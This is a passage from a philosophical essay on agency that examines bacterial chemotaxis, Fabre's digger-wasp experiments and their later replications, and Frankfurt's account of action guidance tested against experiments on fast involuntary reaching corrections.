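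| Case | Defines its own boundary | Changes the terms of the exchange | Acts by its own norms | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Thermostat | no | yes, weakly | no | no |
| Gliding bird | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Parkinsonian tremor | yes | yes | no | no |

The bacterium's place in the table is less certain than it looks. Their example is a bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism, which describes *Rhodobacter* much better than Adler's *E. coli*. They also say that a subsystem that regulates by a fixed norm, regardless of the agent's current state, acts on the agent like an outside constraint. The receptors and motors that steer a mutant towards galactose it cannot use seem to be such a subsystem.

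They could reply that their definition requires only that a change in the exchange helps to maintain the system, as it does when a normal *E. coli* swims towards galactose. Since they define agency relative to a particular exchange, the mutant could be an agent when it swims towards glucose but not when it swims towards galactose. A normal cell and a mutant could then follow the same path to galactose, and only the normal cell would be acting. Moving the galactose around would not tell the two cells apart, but an experimenter could do so by giving them no other food and seeing which one grew.

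### What a useless goal is good for

Bedau also connects goals with benefit, but allows the benefit to go to someone else. For him, water is good for a plant because it promotes interests that the plant has whether or not anyone values it. A steam governor has no interests, but it counts as goal-directed because it benefits the people who use the engine. Even a marble in a bowl can belong to a goal-directed system if someone uses it to check whether a surface is steady. By this reasoning, a thermostat is goal-directed because it benefits the people it keeps warm, although it isn't an agent by the three conditions.

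The galactose mutant is a problem for Bedau because its swimming brings no benefit. He could say that the mutant is seeking food, which would be good for it, and failing to get any. But then he needs a reason to say that its goal is food rather than galactose.

In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue that goal-directed activities are by nature open to mistakes. These activities have to happen when the organism needs them, at the right time and in the right place. Organisms manage this by responding to markers, which are physical signs that usually accompany the thing that matters.

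Hill and colleagues' main example is blood clotting. Platelets, the cells that start a clot, respond to a short repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that an injury exposes, rather than to the injury itself. If they meet the same sequence on a fatty deposit in an artery, they may start a clot where there is no wound and block the artery. Hill and colleagues call this a mistake of misidentification.

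Markers save time. Food takes hours to reach the body's tissues, so an animal that ate until its tissues had enough would eat far too much. Its stomach stretching helps to stop it sooner. A bacterium that responds to a sugar directly may also save time, since it can adjust its direction before it has digested the sugar.

On this view, a cell that swims towards a useless chemical resembling food has made a mistake, and its goal is still nourishment. Hill and colleagues argue similarly about the immune system. Matthen and Levy objected in 1984 that when an immune system attacks the body's own cells, Nagel would have to say that its goal is to destroy them. Hill and colleagues reply that its goal is still to destroy infections, but it can't distinguish the markers on the body's cells from those on an invader.

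The mutant is a harder case than the clot because the galactose is real and the cell has changed. Hill and colleagues' definition requires that an organism be able to use a marker to achieve its goal, so galactose isn't a marker of food for this mutant. They allow for mistaken responses to things that aren't accurate markers, but we can call the mutant's response mistaken only if we already know that its goal is nourishment. Its swimming doesn't show that, so the standard for a mistake has to come from what the cell needs or from what its ancestors gained by swimming the same way.

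Hill and colleagues also describe an animal that does better than the bacterium, the roundworm *C. elegans*. It feeds on bacteria, and some harmful bacteria attract it because they smell like food. After experience with them, the worms start to avoid the smell. Since the smell itself hasn't changed, the worms' new response is good evidence of adaptation to consequences.

### What happens after failure

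Barandiaran and Rama (2025) also look at mistakes, but concentrate on what an animal does next. They give three requirements for behaviour that has a purpose of its own: a goal must shape it from the start, it must be capable of persistence and plasticity, and the way it ends must depend on whether it worked. An animal that succeeds moves on to something else, while one that fails tries again, adjusts its method or gives up in favour of another goal. Endless repetition regardless of the result, as when a faulty washing machine keeps running the same programme, is evidence against a goal.

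They apply this to a well-known error in infants between about 8 and 12 months old. An experimenter hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. After a few seconds' delay, the infant often reaches for A again.

When the toy is moved and infants fail to find it, they look more at the people around them, as though they had expected to find something, and most correct the error after several attempts. Barandiaran and Rama conclude that the infant was trying to get the toy and that a habit of reaching for A got in the way. Their interpretation is plausible, and it gives experimenters a reason to keep watching after an interference test seems to have failed. Someone who recorded only the first reach would conclude that the infant wasn't after the toy.

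Barandiaran and Rama write about animals with nervous systems, so they don't assess bacteria. But an *E. coli* mutant in a tube of galactose shows none of the responses to failure that they look for. Its receptors reset and it resumes tumbling at the usual rate, just as a well-fed cell would.

### Whether the norms belong to the cell

One could object that observers read these norms into the cell. A bacterium stops working without food, but that doesn't imply anything about what it ought to do. The vortex in a draining bathtub also needs water to continue, and nobody thinks it makes a mistake when the bath runs dry.

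Barandiaran and Rama distinguish living things from vortices by pointing out that organisms also produce their own parts. That is a real difference, but it isn't obvious why producing one's own parts should turn a need into a norm. Bedau answers the objection differently, arguing that if people project values onto the world, they also project goals, so values and goals remain linked. He adds that whether a plant is flourishing is much less controversial than whether an act is just, and that we can investigate it like other facts.

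This is a fair defence of the idea that some things are good for a bacterium, but it doesn't show that survival is the only standard to judge it by. Hill and colleagues point out that some organisms sacrifice themselves, perhaps for the sake of a colony. Such an organism is failing by the standard of its own survival but doing well by the colony's. Anyone judging the organism has to choose between these standards or explain why both apply, and can't do that from the chemistry of the individual cell.

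A second worry is that the account excludes artefacts by definition. Barandiaran and colleagues say that robots usually pass for agents only because their parts hold together and an observer finds what they do useful. Barandiaran and Rama accept that artefacts can be goal-directed, but deny that those goals belong to the artefacts.

Neither definition specifies what a system must be made of. Barandiaran and colleagues say that being alive is enough for agency in the right conditions but isn't necessary. They add that the network could consist of patterns of brain activity or social habits instead of chemical reactions. A machine could therefore qualify if its processes kept one another going and it acted to protect them.

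But a robot that coped with every change in the consequences of its actions would still not qualify if a factory made its parts and a technician replaced them, because it would not maintain itself. The mutant *E. coli* maintains itself well but keeps swimming towards a sugar it can't eat.

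## The digger wasp whose cricket is moved

Digger wasps feed their young on prey that is paralysed but still alive. The female of one species, the yellow-winged *Sphex*, digs a burrow in sandy ground, stings a cricket, and drags it back by one antenna. She leaves it with its antennae touching the mouth of the burrow and goes in alone. A few seconds later she puts her head out, seizes the antennae, and pulls the cricket inside.

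The short visit looks like a sensible check before she brings in a heavy load. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre wanted to know how she would respond if something went wrong during it. He published his experiment in 1879, and it appears in English in *The Hunting Wasps* (1916).

### Fabre's experiments

While a wasp was inside her burrow, Fabre moved her cricket a few inches away. She came out, brought it back to the entrance and went in again alone. He repeated this forty times with this wasp, and she did the same each time, never pulling the cricket straight in.

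Most retellings leave out the rest of Fabre's trials. Every wasp he tested in that colony behaved the same way, and so did the next generation there a year later. He then tried a second colony some distance away, where one wasp, after two or three trials, took her cricket by the antennae and dragged it straight into the burrow. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner and some later. The next day, at a third site, the trick fooled the wasps every time.

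Fabre supposed that the wasps had inherited the difference, because they nest where their parents did. He didn't test this, and the soil or the local parasites could also have differed between sites. In a later chapter he calls the wasps that stopped repeating the routine a minority. The philosopher Fred Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, points out that Fabre gives no reason for treating endless repetition as normal. That view fit Fabre's belief that God had created each species together with its behaviour.

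Fabre also interfered with a related species of wasp, which hunts a kind of bush-cricket. He cut off the antennae by which one wasp was dragging her prey, and she gripped the stumps. He cut off the stumps, and she gripped one of the palps, the small feelers beside the mouth. When he removed the palps too, she tried to grip the head, which was too wide for her jaws. She could have dragged the prey by any of its six legs, but she refused a leg even when he held it to her jaws. Two hours later she had gone, leaving her prey beside the open burrow.

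Another wasp was sealing her burrow, with the prey and her egg inside, when Fabre pushed her aside and took out both. She went in, stayed for a few moments, came out and carefully finished sealing the empty burrow. Fabre considered whether she might be saving the burrow for later, so he left it for nearly a week, but it was still sealed and empty. He removed the locust of a wasp of a third species altogether, and she looked around for it, went back down, and then sealed her empty burrow too.

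### How one result became the standard story

Cognitive scientists learned of the forty trials from Dean Wooldridge, an engineer. His book *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963) describes the wasp without naming Fabre and implies that every *Sphex* behaves this way. Wooldridge compared the wasp's routine to subroutines stored in a computer's memory, which run whenever the input meets certain conditions.

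Keijzer traces Wooldridge's account to *The Science of Life* (1931), by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. That book also presents the wasp as machine-like, but the same paragraph describes an American *Sphex* that dragged her prey straight into the burrow after several trials. Wooldridge left out this second wasp.

Dennett began quoting Wooldridge's version in 1973, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter brought it to a wide audience in a 1982 magazine column. In *Sphex*, Hofstadter calls the wasp's behaviour a shocking revelation of the mechanism behind what looks like reflection. He named this quality "sphexishness" and proposed that being conscious is simply having the opposite quality to the highest possible degree. He also joked that the experimenter might have been the one in a rut.

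The story persuades people through repetition. Smith's *Sphexishness, Epistemic Bounds, and A Priori Psychology* describes how the wasp seems prudent at first, then over-cautious, and after a few dozen rounds merely stuck, like a broken record. By then, observers have stopped thinking that she has poor reasons for going back in and conclude that she isn't acting for reasons at all.

Dennett concluded more broadly in 1978 that any behaviour controlled by a finite mechanism must be like the wasp's. If so, an experimenter who interfered often enough could expose a fixed routine in a person too. Smith replies that a finite mechanism can still be very large, and that a person meets only a finite number of situations in a lifetime. Such a mechanism could in principle respond suitably to each of them.

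In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett gave a different argument. As Smith reconstructs it, a physical system can respond only to a signal's form, form does not determine meaning, and avoiding sphexishness requires responding to meaning. Smith suspects that "form" and "meaning" shift in sense between these steps. In language, form fails to determine meaning partly because context matters, but a physical system can respond to context too. Physical facts also seem to determine that smoke means fire.

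By 2009, a web search for *Sphex* together with Dennett's or Hofstadter's name found 967 pages. One philosopher Keijzer quotes had written that an experimenter could catch out all *Sphex* wasps this way. In 2013, the year of Keijzer's review, Merow wrote in *Wasps on Autopilot* that she still knew of no evidence against Wooldridge's account, although she doubted that anyone could tell what a wasp was thinking. Keijzer has since noted that people now tell the story more critically, as an example of how researchers underestimated insects.

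### What later experimenters found

George and Elizabeth Peckham studied the American wasp described in the 1931 book. They were entomologists who had read Fabre and disagreed with him about how much instincts vary. They moved the wasp's grasshopper on three days. On the first day, she fetched it back and went into her burrow alone four times, and the fifth time she dragged it straight in. The next day, she dragged it straight in after the fourth move. On the last day, she went in alone seven times before changing her method.

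In 1941 the Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends reported the same test on *Ammophila*, a digger wasp that hunts caterpillars. He could make a wasp repeat the routine up to twenty times, but eventually she stopped going into the burrow first. She let go of the caterpillar only long enough to turn round, then dragged it in backwards.

Walter Teschner confirmed this maximum of 20 in 1959, but wasps of another *Ammophila* species repeated the visit no more than three or four times. A single wasp of a third kind repeated it 15 times, then came up so fast that she caught the caterpillar before Teschner could move it, which ended the experiment.

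Steiner put a different hunting wasp in unusual situations, though without moving any prey, and concluded in 1971 that it could start new kinds of behaviour. In 1979 Ribi and Ribi found that an Australian *Sphex* went back into her hole several times before taking her prey directly in.

The largest experiment in Keijzer's review is Jane Brockmann's, from 1985. She tested 31 wasps of the species the Peckhams had used. For each wasp she marked 16 positions around the entrance, at 2, 4, 6 and 8 centimetres in four directions, including the spot where the wasp had left her prey. Brockmann put the prey at the other 15 positions in random order, and then back at the original spot.

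| What the wasp did | Wasps |
|---|---|
| Repeated the visit all 15 times | 12 |
| Drew the prey in from another position | 10 |
| Gave up searching for the prey | 5 |
| Did not finish for other reasons | 4 |

When she retested 14 wasps, four stayed in the loop and five broke out of it.

Keijzer concludes that endless repetition is not standard and that the results were mixed from the start. The evidence supports him, since some wasps broke out of the routine in almost every study that moved their prey. But repetition was the most common single outcome in Brockmann's experiment, and because she stopped after 15 moves, nobody knows how long the 12 wasps that kept repeating would have continued. Wooldridge was wrong to present the repetition as universal, since many wasps don't do it.

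### Repeating the same interference

When the cricket is moved once, the wasp puts it back where she left it and inspects the burrow again. At least two explanations fit this behaviour equally well. She may follow a fixed rule of returning displaced prey to where she left it and then going in. Or she may register that something disturbed her prey while the burrow was unguarded, and go in because it is worth checking again.

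In Brockmann's final placement, the prey was where the wasp had left it, and the wasp always drew it in. So finding the prey out of place sends her back for another visit.

Moving the cricket repeatedly can separate the two explanations only if they predict different behaviour later on. The wasp leaves the burrow unguarded whenever she fetches the cricket, so she can't know from her last inspection whether it is still clear, and a check she skips may be the one she needed. A wasp capable of reconsidering might therefore still check on the fortieth visit, though people usually assume she would have stopped long before then, having found the burrow clear every time. Merow makes this point half in jest, suggesting that the wasp may be paranoid rather than mindless.

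Intruders are a real danger. Fabre once saw a smaller wasp of another kind sealing up a burrow while a *Sphex*, apparently its owner, chased her without effect. Inside were four crickets, far more than the smaller wasp's grub would need. But he also knew of flies that never enter the burrow and instead lay their eggs on crickets left at the entrance. An extra inspection therefore helps protect the burrow from intruders but leaves the cricket exposed to flies. An observer who doesn't know which danger is greater at a given site can't say that inspecting forty times is foolish.

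Teschner noticed a simpler reason for going back in. Some wasps enter head first, turn round inside and come out head first to grab the prey. The visit also puts these wasps in position to pull, so a wasp that skipped it would have to learn to turn round at the entrance. He complained that the older reports, including Fabre's, don't make clear whether the wasps were turning inside. Brockmann gave a related explanation, that prey can easily get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards, so she benefits from repositioning it each time.

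These explanations show that the repetition could be useful, but not that the wasp knows why. Natural selection can favour a fixed rule because it usually works, and a wasp that follows the rule doesn't need to compare actions by their expected results. So the wasp could be deliberating when it repeats the behaviour, but the usefulness of repeating doesn't establish that it is.

A wasp that stops repeating the routine is equally hard to interpret. She may be adapting to consequences, since prey she leaves outside now gets moved, or her tendency to inspect may have weakened with each visit. Baerends explained his own wasps' behaviour without assuming that they reconsider. In his theory, an internal state of "drawing in the caterpillar" allows a small set of movements, and a wasp can switch between them.

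The Peckhams tested their wasp on several days, so she is the best case for checking whether anything carried over from one day to the next. If she had learned that leaving her grasshopper outside was a mistake, she should have dragged it straight in sooner each day. She was slightly quicker on the second day and slowest on the last. There is little sign that she kept whatever she learned on one day, although this evidence comes from only one wasp.

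As a control, an experimenter could move the prey the same number of times while the wasp was still on her way home, before she first left it at the entrance. If she then skipped the inspection as often as wasps in the usual test, the extra handling would explain the change, rather than the consequences of leaving the prey outside.

### Changing the interference

In a passage that Smith quotes, Descartes grants that a machine might do some things better than people, but argues that it would inevitably fail at others. He thought that reason is useful in every kind of situation, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of its parts for each action. An experimenter following Descartes would therefore present many different problems instead of repeating one forty times.

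Fabre's other experiments are better evidence of a fixed routine than the forty times he moved the cricket. The wasp that sealed her plundered burrow had just been inside it and could have discovered that it was empty. No intruder or awkward turn explains why she then sealed it. But the wasp that could no longer grip her cricket by the antennae was not wholly rigid, because she tried the stumps and then a palp, though she did not try the legs.

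Other wasps do act on what they find inside. The *Ammophila* wasp that Baerends studied feeds her larva over several days and visits the nest without a caterpillar before bringing more. He replaced natural burrows with plaster ones so he could change the number of caterpillars in them. The wasps adjusted how much they brought according to what they found. One visit affected their behaviour for the rest of that day and even the next. *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp* describes similar visits by *Ammophila pubescens*, which can maintain up to nine burrows. Depending on what she finds, the wasp may bring more food, wait, abandon the burrow, or empty it and start again.

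This is good evidence of compensation, but not yet of adaptation to consequences, because a fixed rule linking the state of the larva to the number of caterpillars would produce the same behaviour. It does show that an inspection can guide what a wasp does next. Someone who had seen only the cricket test might easily have concluded that inspections had no effect on the wasp's behaviour.

The most inventive wasp in Keijzer's review was Teschner's number 91. She nested on a steep slope, where caterpillars often slide away on their own. Six times she brought her caterpillar up to the entrance, turned round, and failed to grab it before it slid. The seventh time she gripped it in the middle instead of at the front, dragged it to a point above the hole, held it back with her legs while she turned, and drew it in. Teschner took this as a new strategy. Trial and error or luck could also have produced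 the behaviour, but it is hard to describe as restarting a routine.

Keijzer suspects that the forty trials impress people largely because the experimenter controls when the wasp acts. In a 2003 study, Barrett and Johnson found that displays which normally look animate stopped looking that way when viewers could start them at will. Fabre, similarly, can send the wasp out for the cricket whenever he likes. But being controllable in this way doesn't rule out agency, since a child who rings a doorbell and hides can bring the same adult to the door several times in a row.

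## A reaching hand that corrects itself against instructions

When the light fades, a person's pupils widen and let in more of the light that remains. This partly offsets the change, so the pupils pass the compensation test. But the person doesn't widen them the way she opens a curtain, and she can't keep them narrow just by deciding to. So a part of someone's body can compensate for interference without the person doing anything.

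The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used this example in his essay *The Problem of Action* (1978). According to Aguilar's *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance* (2020), Frankfurt thought a theory of action must explain both what guidance is and when it comes from the agent rather than from "some local process going on within the agent's body", such as the one that widens the pupils.

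### Guidance by the agent

Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive when a mechanism would adjust it if anything interfered with it. He adds that whatever explains the interference must not also explain the adjustment. If a swirling wind carried a balloon off its line and back, its return would not be purposive, because the wind would explain both movements. This condition, like Nagel's requirement of independence, is hard to apply to the ball in a bowl, because the push alone doesn't explain why the ball comes back.

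For Frankfurt, purposive behaviour is action only if the agent guides it. His best-known example, which Di Nucci quotes in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, is a driver whose car is coasting downhill. Gravity alone moves the car, and the driver is happy with its speed and direction, so he never steers or brakes. Frankfurt says the driver is still guiding the car, because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and could have done so more or less effectively.

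A sleeping driver might follow exactly the same line down an empty road as a driver who is awake. If a log rolled into the road, the driver who was awake would steer around it, while the sleeping driver would hit it. Interference can therefore reveal Frankfurt's distinction, although the driver who is awake is guiding the car whether or not a log ever appears.

The driver guides the car without doing anything to it. Di Nucci points out in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* that Frankfurt's account needs this to be possible, because if guiding were always something the agent did, Frankfurt would be explaining action in terms of more action.

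### Accidents that match an intention

Frankfurt wanted an alternative to the standard theory of action. He objected mainly that the beliefs, desires and intentions that cause actions can also cause accidents, as with Davidson's unnerved climber. In another example, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise wakes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The gunman wanted his enemy dead and his intention led to the death, yet it would be odd to say that he killed his enemy intentionally. Philosophers call these cases deviant causal chains.

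Di Nucci argues that both cases lack control. The climber doesn't control his hand, and nobody can control a herd of wild pigs. Defenders of the standard theory can reply that an intention includes a plan, and that the gunman's plan was for the bullet to hit his enemy in the chest. But the bullet might hit the chest without getting through a bulletproof vest, and the enemy might then fall onto a knife. Adding details to the plan only changes which accident is needed to produce a counterexample. Di Nucci even imagines a shot that follows the plan to the last centimetre, but only because an invisible superhero grabbed the bullet halfway and steered it.

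Frankfurt thought that these accidents would trouble any theory that defines actions by what came before them. On such a theory, a person could lose all connection with her movements at the moment they began and still count as acting. But Frankfurt wrote that while someone acts, "he is necessarily in touch with the movements of his body" (quoted in Butterfill's *Lecture 14*). In the version of the essay reprinted in *The Importance of What We Care About* (1988), he says that actions are as likely to have causes as other events are. He denied only that having a particular kind of cause makes something an action.

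This objection has less force against later versions of the standard theory. Many of the theory's defenders now say that an intention must guide the movement until the movement is finished, which the climber's intention stopped doing when his nerves took over. They agree with Frankfurt that guidance matters but, unlike him, think an intention has to supply it.

### Whether a spider needs intentions

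Frankfurt thought action didn't require an intention, because spiders act too. When a spider scuttles across its web, it moves its legs. If someone picks it up and carries it across, it covers the same distance but does nothing. *Mind and Reality Lecture 11* reconstructs his argument roughly as follows.

1. Spiders sometimes act, and at other times things merely happen to them.
2. The difference between the two is the same in spiders as in people.
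3. Spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate.
4. So intentions do not make the difference in spiders, and therefore they do not make it in people either.

The third step is less certain than it seems. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* describes an experiment with *Portia*, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders. From the top of a pole, the spider could see a lure on one of two ramps. To reach it, the spider had to climb down to the floor, where it could no longer see the lure, and then climb the correct one of two other poles. Sometimes this meant walking past the wrong pole or heading directly away from the lure. The spiders had never used these routes before, but they chose the correct pole significantly more often than the wrong one.

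This is good evidence that *Portia* can plan a route, though planning a route may not require human-like intentions. The lecture uses the result to pose a dilemma for Frankfurt. If spiders have intentions, the third step is false. If some simpler inner state guides them instead, what distinguishes acting from not acting may differ between spiders and people, which puts the second step in doubt.

The second half of the dilemma isn't decisive. Guidance might be the same thing in people and spiders, even if intentions provide it in people and something simpler provides it in spiders, just as clocks can keep time with either a pendulum or a quartz crystal. But Frankfurt could then conclude only that action as such doesn't require intentions, not that they are irrelevant to human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks the goal-directed activity of Frankfurt's spider above involuntary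 behaviour and below intentional action.

### The jumping target

An experiment can set a person's intention against the process that guides their movement and show which of the two the movement follows. Researchers in Lyon published one such experiment in 2000. They asked people to touch a small green dot on a screen with one fingertip. The dot stayed still on 80 per cent of trials, but on the rest it jumped a short distance to the left or right just as the finger set off. The participants did not know in advance which kind of trial was coming, so they prepared every movement in the same way.

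Six people were told to follow the dot if it jumped. Another six were told to stop their hand in mid-air instead and not touch the screen. Each person made 800 movements, with time limits of 200 to 350 milliseconds, and a sound warned them when they were too slow.

Someone trying to stop might fail and touch the place where the dot had first been, but she would have no reason to touch the new place, and the direction of the jump was irrelevant to her task. Yet 9 per cent of the jump trials in this group ended at the new position, significantly more than inaccurate aim could explain. The participants realised what they had done when they touched the screen, and were very frustrated.

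The timing of the forbidden corrections suggests that they were not careless mistakes, which people would have made at any speed. The corrections came mostly in movements that lasted between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Shorter movements ended before the jump could affect them, and longer ones left time to stop. In movements of 200 to 240 milliseconds, there was no detectable difference in how often people corrected, whether they were trying to stop or to follow.

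The correction came before the stop, which is surprising because stopping seems easier. A person can prepare to stop, whereas a correction depends on which way the dot goes.

The researchers then signalled the change by colour. The screen showed a green dot and a red dot, and people had to point at the green one. On some trials the dots swapped colours as the finger set off, so the target changed position as if it had jumped. None of the people told to stop showed a reliable tendency to correct their movement. Those told to follow the green dot could do so, but only by taking longer.

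So the fast correction follows an object that moves, rather than whatever the person is aiming at. An experimenter who used only the colour swap would have concluded that the hand corrects itself slowly and only on instruction.

The researchers also tested I.G., a 29-year-old woman with stroke damage to the back of the parietal lobe on both sides of her brain. This region, near the top and back of the head, helps guide movements by sight. She could see the dot jump and say which way it went. The table compares her with three people her age who had no brain damage.

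| Signal and instruction | People without brain damage | I.G. |
|---|---|---|
| Dot jumps, follow it | Mostly fast corrections | Mostly slow corrections |
| Dot jumps, stop | Fast corrections on about 10% of jump trials | No corrections |
| Colours swap, follow green | Slow corrections only | Slow corrections only |
| Colours swap, stop | No corrections | No corrections |

I.G. was worse than the others at following the dot but better at obeying the instruction to stop, and she stopped about as quickly as they did. She said stopping was easier, because to change direction she first had to work out which way the dot had gone. The others generally said that redirecting the hand took less concentration than stopping it.

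In a preliminary test, a woman with damage to one frontal lobe had a different problem. She followed the dot every time it jumped, even though the instructions were to stop and she could repeat them throughout the experiment. These are only two patients, but their results suggest that correcting the hand quickly and holding it back depend on different parts of the brain.

### Ignoring the jump

An instruction to stop leaves some doubt about what the person wants. Someone who means to touch the dot, and to stop if it jumps, still means to touch it until she registers the jump. If her hand follows the dot during that fraction of a second, it is carrying out her intention to touch the dot but violating her intention to stop if it jumps.

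Later experimenters asked people to ignore the jump and keep going to the dot's original position, so the instruction conflicted with the correction from the start. People were largely able to do this, which shows that the correction is not inevitable. But in an experiment published in 2010, participants still made a significant number of corrections they were trying not to make. They made fewer if they did this task before the task of following the dot, and it made little difference whether the dot jumped on 20 or 50 per cent of trials. The experimenters recorded only where each finger landed, so they would have missed any movement that veered towards the new position and then came back. The hand may therefore have responded to the jump more often than the results show.

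Another experiment from the same year also had people compare each sound in a series with the one before. This second task didn't affect how often they corrected their reach when they were trying to follow the dot or to stop, but it made them worse at ignoring the jump. Holding the hand back seems to take mental effort, while letting it follow the dot seems to take very little.

The hand is therefore quite unlike the pupil. Asking someone to ignore a jumping dot removes most of her hand's corrections, but asking her to keep her pupils narrow in a dark room would have little effect.

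### A better interference

The hand easily passes the compensation test. It reaches a target that has moved, and takes no longer than it would to reach a still one. It adjusts too quickly for the person to have compared possible actions, and sometimes adjusts when the person is trying to do something else. An experimenter who moved the target and tested only people trying to follow it would see excellent pointing and attribute all of it to them.

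Moving the target shows that something is compensating, but not whether the person is doing it. An experimenter can find out by also changing what the person is trying to do and seeing whether the compensation changes too. If a passenger told the coasting driver to pull over, he would start to steer towards the kerb. The pupils would carry on as before. The hand is in between. In movements of under 240 milliseconds, it made the same corrections whether people were trying to follow the dot or to stop, but in movements of more than about 300 milliseconds, it did what they intended.

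It is harder to say whether the fast corrections pass the strongest version of the test. For the people who were trying to stop, following the dot led only to failure, so a process that adapted to consequences should have done it less and less. The Lyon researchers analysed their trials by speed rather than by order, so their results do not show whether this happened. In the 2010 experiment, people ignored the jump better if they had not just practised following it, so recent experience has some influence. But they may have changed how hard they tried, without the correcting mechanism itself learning anything.

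### What makes the guidance the agent's own

Frankfurt's own account makes it difficult for him to describe the forbidden corrections in the obvious way, as movements guided by a local process, like those of the pupils. He says that when a person acts, the working of such a mechanism normally is "our guidance of our behaviour", and she doesn't have to supervise it. So when someone is trying to follow the dot and her hand swerves after it, the swerve is part of how she guides her hand.

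But between 200 and 240 milliseconds, the hand swerved in the same way and just as often in people who were trying to stop. If the agent guided the swerve in one group, Frankfurt needs a reason to deny that the agent guided it in the other. He can't appeal to the driver's readiness to intervene, because nobody in either group could have intervened in time. The clearest difference is that one group wanted the hand to follow the dot and the other did not. Frankfurt could accept this and still deny that actions need a particular kind of cause, since what people want while they are moving is a fact about the present. But he would be relying on the sort of mental state he had hoped to leave out when he compared people with spiders.

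The word "guidance" doesn't settle the question either. *Mind and Reality Lecture 11* points out that the structure of a web guides a spider's steps and a road guides a driver. Babcock and McShea would count the web and the road as fields that direct something from outside. An account of agency has to explain what is special about guidance that comes from the agent.

*Agential capacities* argues that neither of the main traditions in the philosophy of action has done this. Defenders of the standard theory often say that an intention guides a movement through a feedback mechanism. But thermostats and the body's hormone system also contain feedback mechanisms, so these philosophers still have to say which ones amount to guidance by a person. Philosophers in the other tradition hold that people have basic capacities to act. This ensures that the guidance belongs to the person only by assuming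 it, and it doesn't explain how such capacities relate to anything psychologists have found.

The paper itself proposes that a person's capacity to guide consists in her executive system. Psychologists use this term for the system that regulates other parts of the mind, such as perception, memory and the control of movement, so that they work together on a task. The paper argues for this only for visual attention, as when a birdwatcher ignores a bright light while she searches the treetops for a robin, but suggests the same may be true of human action in general.

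Another of the paper's examples closely resembles the jumping dot. A barista reaches for a mug, and when it slides off the shelf, he redirects his hand. The paper counts this as guidance by the barista, and usually it would be. But the Lyon experiment suggests that his hand might start to follow the mug even if he had decided to let it fall, perhaps because it was full of boiling water.

We can plausibly tell these cases apart by whether the executive system is involved. Ignoring the jump became harder when people had a second task, as we would expect if the executive system holds the hand back. The second task didn't affect the fast correction, so the correction seems to run without much help from that system. On this view, the person guides her hand when she keeps it from following the dot, but not when it follows the dot against her will.

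Cases where someone wants to follow the dot are less clear. People corrected more often when they were trying to, and the second task did not interfere with this at all. So an intention can strengthen the fast correction while making little demand on the executive system. Perhaps the executive system sets the hand's task beforehand and does not intervene during the movement, and perhaps that is enough for the person to count as guiding the hand.

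One could also say that the person performs the correction without intending to. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* discusses the philosopher Kent Bach's suggestion that some actions, such as ducking under a flying object, are too automatic to be intentional. But someone who ducks usually has no objection to ducking, whereas the people who touched the new position were trying to do something else and immediately regretted touching it. In that respect they were a little like the patients Aguilar mentions with anarchic hand syndrome, in which one hand makes complicated movements that the patient does not regard as her own.

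Aguilar also describes a danger in looking for the answer inside the person. If a local process in the body is not the agent, it is unclear why an intention or a system in the brain should be. Philosophers call this the problem of the absent agent. Appealing to the executive system avoids it only if there is a good reason to identify the person with that system more than with the one that moves her hand. The best reason is probably that the executive system draws on much more of what she perceives, remembers and wants.

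### Movements too fast to guide

Frankfurt's account may also exclude too much. Kelley's *A Control Theory of Action* contrasts a leopard, which adjusts its movements throughout an attack, with a frog, whose strike at a fly is too fast to correct. The frog still seems to act. Aguilar accepts that such fast actions are an exception to the idea that agents stay in touch with their movements.

The Lyon experiment contains a human example. Nobody managed to follow the dot in a movement that took less than about 200 milliseconds. Yet when the dot stayed still, a person who touched it in 150 milliseconds plainly did so on purpose. Frankfurt could reply that she might still have compensated for some other disturbance, such as a knock to her elbow, or that she guided the whole attempt, including taking aim. The first reply would be harder to make about every fast movement, and the second weakens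 his emphasis on what happens during the movement.

Kelley proposes instead that an action is a movement the mover controls, where control requires an aim but not a feedback mechanism. On this account, an action is a success by the agent's own standards. The frog's strike is an action if the frog was aiming to catch the fly. A forbidden correction seems not to be an action, because it was a failure by the participant's own standards.

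But Kelley also allows several things to set the standard, including the representations the brain uses to control movement. If such a representation directs the hand to the dot's new position, the forbidden correction succeeds by that standard but fails by the person's intention. To get a clear verdict, Kelley would have to say which standard counts when they conflict.

### The standby intervener

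Di Nucci claims that Frankfurt's account of guidance conflicts with Frankfurt's own famous argument about moral responsibility. Many philosophers had accepted that people are responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. In 1969 Frankfurt offered a counterexample. In Di Nucci's version, Black wants Jones to kill Smith, and he is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to decide against it, Black will manipulate his brain and nerves so that he decides to kill Smith and does so. Jones decides to kill Smith for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes. Jones seems fully responsible, although he would have killed Smith whatever he had been about to decide.

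Di Nucci replies that, if action requires guidance, Jones would have killed Smith only if Black had not intervened. With Black in control of his nerves, Jones could not have adjusted or prevented his movements. Those movements would have killed Smith, but the killing would have been Black's action, much as a blow from a baton is the action of the police officer who swings it. Jones could therefore have avoided killing Smith, so the counterexample fails.

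Black's intervention could be less drastic, like that of a passenger who grabs the wheel just long enough to take the right exit and then lets Jones drive the rest of the way. Jones would be guiding the car again, and getting to Smith might take a good deal of careful driving. Di Nucci answers that Jones was not going to kill Smith, so he would turn back once he had the wheel. Black would then have to keep correcting him, which amounts to taking over.

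This answer assumes that Black's interference wears off. If Black changed Jones's mind so thoroughly that he stayed determined to kill Smith, Jones would follow Smith if he ran and aim again if he missed. Frankfurt says that the history of a movement does not determine whether it is an action, so he could count this as guidance by Jones and keep both of his views. He would then have to accept that someone can guide an action even when another person put the decision into his head. Di Nucci would probably reject the combination for that reason. He sees the conflict as a reason to give up the counterexample and keep the account of guidance.

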